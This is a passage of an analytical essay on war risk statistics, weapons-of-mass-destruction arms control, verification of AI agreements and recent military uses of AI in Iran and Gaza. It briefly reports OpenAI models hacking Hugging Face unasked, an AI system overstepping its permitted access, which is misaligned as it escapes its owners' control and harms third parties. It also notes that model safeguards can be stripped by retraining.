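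Clauset's results show that we can conclude little from the data about whether large wars have become less likely. Large wars in this test are the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. On average, one began every 6.2 years from 1823 to 1939, every 2.7 years from 1914 to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. But when Clauset simulated histories in which the risk never changed, 62% of them contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the postwar one, and about 11% contained one as violent as the era of the world wars. The postwar pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant.

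The risk may still have fallen, but not dramatically enough to stand out yet. Clauset also suggests that Europe may have become more peaceful while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, so that the two trends cancelled out. And the test covers all large wars between states, including the Iran–Iraq war. Great-power wars are such a small fraction of these that they could have become much rarer without visibly changing the total.

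The two sides disagree partly about whether to divide war deaths by world population. Pinker's side does, which makes the decline look much clearer. Clauset objects that this amounts to assuming that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. Martelloni, Di Patti and Bardi (2018), in *Pattern Analysis of World Conflicts over the past 600 years*, found that the number of wars has risen since 1400 but has fallen relative to population. In their data, a log-normal curve fits the raw death tolls best, while a power law best fits the tolls divided by population, so dividing by population changes the shape of the distribution's tail as well as the trend.

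Both sides can be right because they are measuring different things. World population has more than tripled since 1939, so another war with 65 million deaths would kill less than 1% of humanity, compared with nearly 3% in the Second World War. If the absolute sizes of wars have stayed the same, each person's risk of dying in one has fallen. That lower individual risk does not make a war with ten million deaths any less likely.

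The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026) recorded 65 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records begin in 1946. Eight of the 65 were between states, also a record and up from two in 2023. Thirteen of the 65 killed at least 1,000 people in battle that year. Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people, 94,700 of them in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

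The total rose from about 188,000 in 2024 largely because more civilians were massacred. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, reports that deaths from one-sided violence against civilians rose from 14,200 to 76,500, mainly because of Sudan. That increase is larger than the rise in the total. Battle deaths in conflicts involving states fell to about 153,000 but were still very high, and Rustad finds that more of them occurred in the past five years than in the previous twenty. War between the United States and Iran followed in 2026.

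These numbers are evidence against the idea that states have stopped fighting each other, but they are weaker evidence about very large wars. A conflict needs only 25 battle deaths in a year to count, and none of the eight between states in 2025 had a great power on each side. The year's death toll was about a fortieth of the threshold for a global catastrophe. The worry is that an existing war could escalate. Taken literally, the 1% yearly chance of a tenfold increase would apply to Ukraine too, where such an increase would mean nearly a million deaths in a single year.

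### The chance of a great-power war this century

Stephen Clare, the researcher who wrote the 80,000 Hours guide, puts the chance of some kind of great-power war before 2050 at about one in three, and considers anything from 10% to 50% reasonable. Clare starts from the past five centuries, which saw about two such wars per century, or a 2% chance each year. If that rate still holds, the chance of at least one over the next 80 years is about 80%. At the same rate, the chance of avoiding one for the 80 years since 1945 would have been about 20%, which is low but far from impossible.

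Clare estimates a 45% chance of a great-power war by 2100. The estimate combines two hypotheses, one that the risk is constant and the other that it fell to about a fifth of its old level after the Second World War. Clare first gave the constant-risk hypothesis 65% and the other 35%. But 77 years without a great-power war had a 21% chance if the risk was constant and a 73% chance if it had fallen, so the updated weights are 35% and 65%. The chance of a war over the following 77 years is 79% under the first hypothesis and 27% under the second, and Clare's estimate is the weighted average of the two.

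That method is sensible, but the starting weights and the size of the supposed fall are both guesses. It implies only about a 20% chance by 2050, so the one-in-three figure presumably reflects a lot of judgement about present tensions, including the competition over AI.

Clare also draws on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. In March 2023, its forecasters gave a 20% chance of a world war with more than ten million deaths before 2050. That June, they gave a 17% chance of a war between the United States and China before 2035, and a 19% chance of one between China and India. These forecasts predate the recent rise in conflicts between states.

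The forecasts do not fit well with Clare's view that the next great-power war would probably cause fewer than a million casualties. If there is a one-in-three chance of a great-power war by 2050 and a 20% chance of one that kills more than ten million people, then about 60% of great-power wars would have to kill that many. Either such wars are more dangerous than Clare thinks or the Metaculus forecast is too high. The second seems more likely because most wars stay small, but a nuclear exchange could make a great-power war very different from most wars.

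Near misses, which don't show up in statistics on battle deaths, are another reason not to put the chance close to zero. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace because of a navigation error. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters armed with nuclear weapons took off to protect it, but the pilot turned back in time.

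### Could a war kill everyone?

Clare puts the chance that war directly causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at 0.05% to 2%. He estimated the chance of extinction at 0.025% to 1%, then doubled it to allow for wars that leave survivors but permanently damage humanity's future. For him, such damage includes a collapse without recovery and a victorious dictatorship that entrenches itself worldwide.

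The upper-end estimate starts from Braumoeller's power law, under which any new war has at least a one-in-3,300 chance of killing everyone. Clauset's parameters give a similar chance, about one in 3,000. At Braumoeller's rate, fifty wars in a century would carry a 1.5% chance of extinction. Clare considers this too high, because an extinction-level war would be more than 100 times larger than the Second World War, its logistics would be enormously complex, and leaders would have strong reasons to stop before everyone was dead. The estimate may also be too low, because the data leave out civilian deaths and include many nineteenth-century wars fought with horses and cannon.

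Clare based the lower end of the range on weapons instead of past wars. 80,000 Hours had put the direct risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear weapons at 0.01% over the next 100 years. Clare attributed half of this, 0.005%, to escalation in a major conflict. He then assumed the same figure for biological weapons, AI, future weapons and conventional war, and added the five to get 0.025%. These are rough guesses, and using the same number for five very different dangers shows how little anyone knows about them.

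*Can a war cause human extinction*, by Vasco Grilo, gives a much lower estimate: a yearly chance of extinction from war of about 6 in 100 trillion. Grilo fitted 111 types of curve to yearly combatant deaths as a share of world population, using only the deadliest tenth of years since 1816, and took the median of the results. He offers this as a starting point before considering modern weapons, but argues that moving far from it would require extraordinary evidence. He uses yearly shares because births replace the dead in a long war; world population grew during both world wars.

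One of the 111 curves, a power law, gave a yearly risk of 0.012%, nearly identical to Clare's earlier estimate. A generalised Pareto distribution, a more flexible curve whose tail can end at a maximum, gave a risk of exactly zero. Both curves matched the data almost perfectly. We therefore cannot tell from the historical record whether the risk is about 1% per century or zero, and the estimate depends on which curve is chosen.

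Grilo prefers to combine the curves by taking their median, because one extreme curve can dominate an average. But for estimating expected harm, an average weighted by each curve's plausibility seems right, and the extreme curves should matter. Even a 1% chance that the power law is correct yields an extinction risk of about 0.01% per century, some twenty million times Grilo's figure. In reply to Grilo, Clare conceded that an earlier estimate of 1% this century was too high, but pointed out that Grilo's figure amounts to one extinction every 15 trillion years, even though the world has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads.

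Clare has the stronger argument, though the power law deserves little trust so far beyond the data. The PRIO review faults Braumoeller for extrapolating it across two or even three orders of magnitude without evidence. Even a much shorter extrapolation is very uncertain. Clauset estimated a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths, according to Nautilus' *Here's why our postwar long peace is fragile*, but with a 5% chance that it would come within 400 years and a 5% chance that it would take more than 11,000.

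A more basic problem with extrapolating from battle deaths is that armies would probably stop functioning long before a conventional war killed everyone. A war that caused extinction would have to kill people far from any front, for example through a famine after nuclear strikes darkened the sky, or through an engineered disease that kept spreading after the fighting ended. No war since 1816 has worked that way. Clare's estimate from weapons is crude, but it at least addresses the right danger.

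## What do chemical, biological and nuclear weapons show, and is AI like them?

Governments have built chemical, biological and nuclear weapons that could kill people far from any front, and have spent a century trying to limit them. People often cite these weapons of mass destruction as a precedent in arguments about AI. Analysts have compared AI to electricity, extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, but according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), the comparison with nuclear weapons appears to have prevailed.

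### Chemical weapons

On 22 April 1915 the German army opened nearly 6,000 cylinders of chlorine near the Belgian town of Ypres and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines. The chemist Fritz Haber had organised the attack. An 1899 declaration prohibited projectiles that spread poison gas, but this attack used cylinders instead. Britain and France soon replied with gas of their own. By 1918 gas had killed about 90,000 soldiers, around 1% of the war's military deaths, and injured roughly a million more. More than half of those killed by gas were Russians, who had few good masks.

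The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but states could still make and store them, and many reserved the right to retaliate. Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935–36, and Japan used gas in China. In Europe, armies kept large stocks during the Second World War but hardly used them in battle. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its leaders feared retaliation and wrongly suspected that the Allies had nerve agents too. Gas still killed far more people in the Second World War than in the First. The Nazis murdered well over two million people with it, most of them Jews, in gas chambers and vans, which a treaty on methods of warfare could not have prevented.

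Iraq broke the protocol on a large scale during its war with Iran. UN investigators confirmed in 1984 that Iranian soldiers had been exposed to mustard gas and a nerve agent, but the Security Council did little, and Iraq kept using chemical weapons until 1988. They killed perhaps 20,000 Iranian soldiers, and 3,200 to 5,000 civilians in a single attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja.

Peacetime accidents with chemical weapons have killed few people. The best-known one killed about 6,000 sheep in Utah in 1968, after an army aircraft sprayed a nerve agent nearby. By contrast, a gas leak at a civilian pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed at least 3,800 people in 1984.

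The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned production and possession as well as use, and created an organisation that inspects military sites and civilian chemical plants. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013 but went on using chemical weapons and did not comply with inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the penalty was the suspension of some of Syria's rights under the convention.

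### Biological weapons

Japan is the only state to have used biological weapons on a large scale in modern war. Its Unit 731, led by the army doctor Shiro Ishii, killed at least 3,000 prisoners in experiments in occupied Manchuria. Japanese forces also dropped plague-infected fleas on Chinese cities and put cholera and typhoid into wells. Estimates of the resulting deaths range from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand, and are uncertain because these diseases were already common in wartime China. The weapons were hard to control. In 1942 Japanese troops entered an area their own side had contaminated, and by one account about 1,700 of them died.

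The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because officials thought the weapons too slow and unpredictable to be much use to a country with nuclear weapons. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them at an ostensibly civilian drug and vaccine organisation called Biopreparat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

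In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and some leading American scientists found this plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian researchers mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. In 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five Americans, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory had sent them.

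A much deadlier accident may have come from civilian research. The influenza virus that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from the 1950s, which suggests that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. The pandemic killed perhaps 700,000 people. This explanation is unproven, but if it is right, the accident killed more people than battlefield gas in the First World War and the two atomic bombs combined.

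### Nuclear weapons

The United States built the first nuclear weapons with British and Canadian help. Refugee physicists such as Leo Szilard had urged it to do so because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first, although Germany never came close. The bombs it dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of the year. Ordinary incendiary bombs had killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night that March.

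In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. An international organisation would have controlled the raw materials for bombs and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss why the plan failed. One concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. Others also cite secrecy, domestic politics and worries about sovereignty. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

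The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, succeeded where the Baruch Plan failed. One explanation in Hatz's review is that by then each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian programmes stay civilian, with about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 states might have the bomb by 1975, but only nine have it now. Yet in the 1980s inspectors missed secret weapons work at an Iraqi site they visited regularly, because they looked only at what Iraq had declared.

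Several accidents could have been catastrophic. In January 1961 an American bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over North Carolina, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. On 26 September 1983 computers at a Soviet early-warning centre indicated one American missile launch, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and distrusted the new satellite system, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov's superiors might well have waited for ground radar to confirm an attack, so it is unclear how close this came to war. Still, people often cite the case when arguing against giving AI command of nuclear weapons.

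New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. It expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, blames the war in Ukraine and American doubts about whether the US arsenal was large enough, given China's nuclear build-up. In May 2026, a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals.

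### Why some limits held

Weapons of mass destruction have probably killed fewer than a million people in war. That is a small fraction of the deaths in the two world wars, nearly all of which came from shells, bullets, ordinary bombs, hunger or disease. The weapons people feared most have therefore done little so far to make war deadlier. Nuclear weapons may still deserve that fear, even though nobody has used them in war for eighty years, because a single nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions.

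Much of the danger arose inside military institutions in peacetime, as with the anthrax leak, the bomber crash and Petrov's false alarm. Secrecy also made the leak harder to investigate. These cases partly support Biddle's argument, because they show that armed forces can endanger the public without a war. But for the same reason, a history of deaths in war is the wrong evidence for that danger.

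Limits held best when other countries could see a violation, or when armies gave up little by complying. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all kept to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, where a violation would send detectable fallout across borders. The superpowers could also limit missiles because they could count each other's silos by satellite. Armies gave up little by forgoing gas, because it was of limited use against troops with masks and an army that used it could expect gas in return.

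Neither condition is enough alone. Other countries could see what Iraq was doing but didn't make it stop. American officials thought biological weapons had little military value, but the Soviet Union built them, probably because cheating on a treaty without inspections was easy and Soviet leaders suspected the Americans of cheating too.

The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) found that nearly 40% of all arms control agreements have no oversight, which it considers a political choice. It also found that independent verification has declined for thirty years, after a surge of new agreements in the 1990s.

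### Is AI like these weapons?

AI resembles nuclear weapons in some ways and biological ones in others.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Little; many pathogens occur in nature | Advanced chips, for now |
| Ease of copying | Each bomb needs more material | Pathogens reproduce | Anyone with a model's files can copy it |
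| Main owners | Governments | Governments | Companies |
| Civilian value of the technology | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Visibility of violations | High for tests, lower for secret enrichment | Low | High for large data centres, low for small ones |
| Can act against its owner's intent | No, though accidents happen | Can spread beyond its target | Yes |

The most disputed part of the comparison is whether controlling chips could limit AI as controlling uranium limits nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no equivalent of uranium or plutonium, because smugglers have moved advanced chips into China and Chinese companies may eventually make their own. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are more optimistic because so few companies make the necessary parts and equipment. TSMC in Taiwan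 makes almost all advanced logic chips, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. A handful of factories is easier to watch than the world's uranium mines, but this advantage may not last. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability, whereas physics sets the amount of plutonium a bomb needs.

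Copying is a bigger problem. Someone who steals a model, unlike someone who steals a bomb, can run as many copies as their computers allow. Other countries can notice when reactors or centrifuges cross a border, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) explains, but very little can stop a model from spreading once a company releases it openly. Users can also remove its safeguards cheaply with further training. Limits on chips therefore work mainly before someone has trained and released a dangerous model.

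Governments built the first nuclear weapons, while companies are building advanced AI and competing to lead. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, follow an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison in listing this among the main differences, and they worry that companies may undervalue national interests. Gibbons also sees a similarity, since an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that others might use to harm millions. Company involvement may make agreements easier in one respect because, as Perry World House notes, the standards and tests for commercial AI are already partly public.

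AI's civilian value rules out most simple bans. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, but nearly every industry has a use for AI. *AI and Arms Control*, from the Center for a New American Security, concludes that an absolute ban on military AI is probably infeasible but that governments could restrict particular uses. Chemical weapons offer a helpful precedent because inspectors have worked for decades in an industry that mostly makes fertiliser, plastics and medicines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that some researchers see the Chemical Weapons Convention's controls on precursor chemicals as a strong analogy for controls on computing power. However, nobody has a test for whether an AI model is dangerous that is as reliable as an inspector's test for a banned chemical.

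Fujimoto and Benz illustrate this problem with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, so experts built a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. AI has no comparable measurement that experts on both sides would accept. Research into the inner workings of models might eventually provide one, but it isn't mature enough yet.

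AI differs most from the older weapons in that it can act against its owner's intent. A bomb can explode by accident, and a pathogen can infect the army that released it, but neither can plan. Nobody had asked the OpenAI models to hack Hugging Face, for example. Even if that was only a malfunction, as Biddle thinks, it points to a problem for arms control treaties, which assume that a government can comply if it chooses to. A government that could not control its own AI systems might break an agreement without meaning to, so inspectors would need to check whether the systems were safe as well as whether the government was honest.

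### Electricity or the bomb?

The main alternative to the nuclear comparison treats AI as a general-purpose technology. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe argue that theories of military innovation focus on narrow inventions such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers, even though broader technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer arguably changed war more. They expect general-purpose technologies to affect armies broadly but after a delay, and partly by making the wider economy more productive. On this view, a country would benefit less from one brilliant AI weapon than from using AI well throughout its economy and army.

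In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may transform society as electricity and the internet did, but they reject treating it as a separate, highly autonomous species. According to AI Frontiers, a nuclear weapon has all-or-nothing value, since even an old, crude one changes how other states behave, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

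This view explains what armies have mostly gained from AI so far, but it assumes that AI will keep behaving like earlier general-purpose technologies, none of which could do research or improve itself. AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence could give whoever builds it first a lasting advantage, though it calls the concept ambiguous and unproven.

The best reason to compare AI with the bomb is that one country might reach superintelligence months before its rivals and use it to disarm them. The closest precedent would then be the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, and electricity would be a poor guide. Officials already make this comparison. A commission that advises the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024, and the US energy secretary has called the race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons recounts. The Modern War Institute's *An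 Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts regularly look to the Manhattan Project and Cold War deterrence for lessons about superintelligence.

Fujimoto and Benz defend the comparison on other grounds. They think that military AI could pose dangers of a similar scale, and that nuclear history is the longest record of hostile great powers agreeing on limits they could check. Hatz argues, even more modestly, that a precedent can be useful where it doesn't fit, because people can learn from it what to avoid and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Between 1944 and 1951, serious people considered giving an international body control of the world's most powerful weapon, an idea that would normally have sounded naive.

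However, AI would be most like the bomb if it could give one country a decisive lead, and in that case the treaties that limited the bomb would also be hardest to repeat. The more decisive the lead, the less reason the leading country would have to accept limits. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles after each became able to destroy the other, but there would be no such balance in a race that one side could win permanently. Some strategists hope that threats of sabotage could create a balance instead.

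### Could countries check a limit on AI?

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections mattered, but they also gave each side a chance to spy. Daley (2026) stresses in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government would accept, and that neither came from seismology. The negotiators failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

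Daley applies this history to a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare every AI training run above a certain size. To check compliance, each would want to know how many chips the other has, how they are connected and what they are used for. The same information would reveal how fast the other could mobilise its computers and which sites do secret work. Fear of spying would lead governments to share less. That would leave more doubt about compliance, which opponents at home could use to demand tougher inspections. Better monitoring technology might not break this cycle, since software that is good at spotting a forbidden training run is also good at extracting secrets.

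Cryptography might help. An article in Lawfare describes how one country could run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result is genuine without revealing the data. Daley wants monitoring systems that tell inspectors whether a country is complying and as little else as possible, but considers it a conjecture that this would work against a determined state. The cycle is also a conjecture, although the talks of 1963 fit it well.

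*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) warns that AI researchers tend to confuse two jobs that nuclear verification keeps separate. The IAEA inspects countries to confirm that their civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use, while arms control treaties let rival states check each other's weapons. According to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), missile treaties did the second job with satellites and, in some cases, declarations and on-site inspections. An AI agreement might need both kinds of verification. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would gather AI chips into declared sites where inspectors could see what the chips were doing or confirm that they were switched off.

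Declared sites are easier to check, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared ones to fail first. They measure each data centre's computing power in equivalents of the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, another proposal sets the limit at 10^25, and two more set it at 10^27. The last three columns below give the time a site would need to reach each limit, assuming that an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second and that training achieves 40% of that rate.

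| H100-equivalents | Power | Appearance from outside | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually large cooling equipment | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |

Satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts. One automated classifier missed all four data centres below that size in its sample. A limit of 10^27 would therefore be fairly safe from small hidden sites today, but a site too small for satellites to find reliably could break the strictest limit within days or weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a government trying to hide a site might conceal one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.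 Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips may be unaccounted for, enough to fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips.

A pause in AI development becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that can sustain a pause as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs neither of them more than it gains. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats could catch up with the frozen frontier faster each year, leaving the other less time to respond. In the calibrated model, the pause can last at most 25.5 months if both sides also do verified safety research, and 31.8 months if monitoring costs fall by half. The inputs aren't known well enough to justify such precise figures, but the mechanism is plausible. Limits on military uses might last longer because,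 as Perry World House points out, armies take years to absorb new technology.

Technical work on verification can start before governments are ready to agree. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July to support tools for pacing AI development. Baker thinks enough preparation could reduce the difficulties of verifying AI agreements to levels that proved manageable in nuclear arms control. The nuclear test-ban talks offer some support for this. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. About 300 stations now monitor for explosions and sample the air for traces of them, but the treaty has not entered into force because the United States and several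 other countries have not ratified it. Panda and McKeon expect politics to be a bigger obstacle than technology for AI too.

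## What has AI done in war so far?

Armies have already used AI in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, though governments have yet to agree on binding limits for it. Most of this AI is decision-support software, and in its best-known failures people acted, or nearly acted, on wrong information.

### The Chinese ship

The incident behind Biddle's article happened in the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined this with public information and classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications), and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons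 programme. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst then used AI again to format the finding as an official intelligence report, and circulated it.

Commanders believed the report and prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four anonymous sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and the other two said military aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and cancelled the interception, and the ship continued its voyage.

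CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes that it is also unclear how officials discovered the error. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, according to Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately answer questions either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). In China's state-run Global Times, Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026) quoted analysts who wanted China and the United States to set up ways to stop technical failures from becoming security crises.

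One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", which may be an exaggeration. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed it for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found none. China was furious, but the dispute stayed diplomatic. The 2026 operation was riskier, because armed Americans would have boarded the ship by surprise in the middle of a war. Still, a diplomatic crisis seems a much more likely result than fighting between the two countries.

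The Yinhe affair also shows that intelligence services could make this kind of mistake without AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now studies wargames at Stanford University, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see what it is based on. CNN's sources said that errors comparable to the AI mistake had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

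### Maven and the school in Minab

The main American system for this kind of work is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. It also works out which unit is best placed to strike a target and suggests a route and munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Planning that used to take hours or days now takes minutes. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), the Pentagon gave Maven long-term status as a "program of record" in March 2026, and the system supported nearly all of about 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

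The war began on 28 February. About an hour after the bombing started, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported at least 175 deaths. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to Egypt Independent. Bloomberg later put the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

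The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what is known comes from officials who spoke to journalists. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. Satellite images show that the school was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and later had its own entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still coded the building as a military target in the data it passed to Central Command, according to The New York Times (2026).

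An American analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. These details come from Bloomberg's account of the inquiry, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026).

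CNN's sources described officials paying too little attention to software, rather than relying on it too much as in Bloomberg's account. Three of them said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets gave repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored these for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in one system and the misplaced trust was in another, though they imply different lessons.

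Nobody has shown that AI mistook a school for a base. The false label was already in the database, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers had little reason to doubt it unless they compared old satellite images with new ones. A similar error occurred in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency, and military databases still listed the embassy at its old address. AI's most likely contribution in Iran was speed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Checking so many entries by hand would have slowed the campaign.

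Since then, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command has added more public information to its reviews and must update its information on planned targets more thoroughly before a strike. But Maven still can't correct the official databases. The changes should help with cases like Minab, although analysts may come to assume that any unflagged target is safe to hit. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility for the Minab strike. Its commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, has testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

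### Lavender in Gaza

Israel used AI in Gaza to choose people to target as well as buildings. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine described a system called Lavender, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at its peak it marked up to 37,000 as suspected militants. According to Keating, soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its selections, despite evidence that as many as 10% were wrong. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

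If the 10% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Israel did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of wrongful deaths. The error rate reportedly came from a manual check of several hundred cases, and it depends on who counts as a militant.

The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It said Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The disagreement may partly be over words, since a database that ranks people could be either a reference tool or a target list, depending on how carefully officers check its results. No outside investigator has had the access needed to settle this.

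Later reporting points to human decisions as a major cause of civilian deaths. In December 2024 The New York Times found that an order issued at the start of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a single strike, even against low-ranking fighters. In August 2025 The Guardian and its Israeli partners reported that a classified army database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead when Gaza's health ministry counted 53,000 deaths. Those figures would mean that about five in six of the dead were civilians, or somewhat fewer if the list omitted many fighters. The army disputed the figures. If officers bombed targets at home under such rules, even a perfectly accurate Lavender would not have saved the targets' families.

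### Drones in Ukraine

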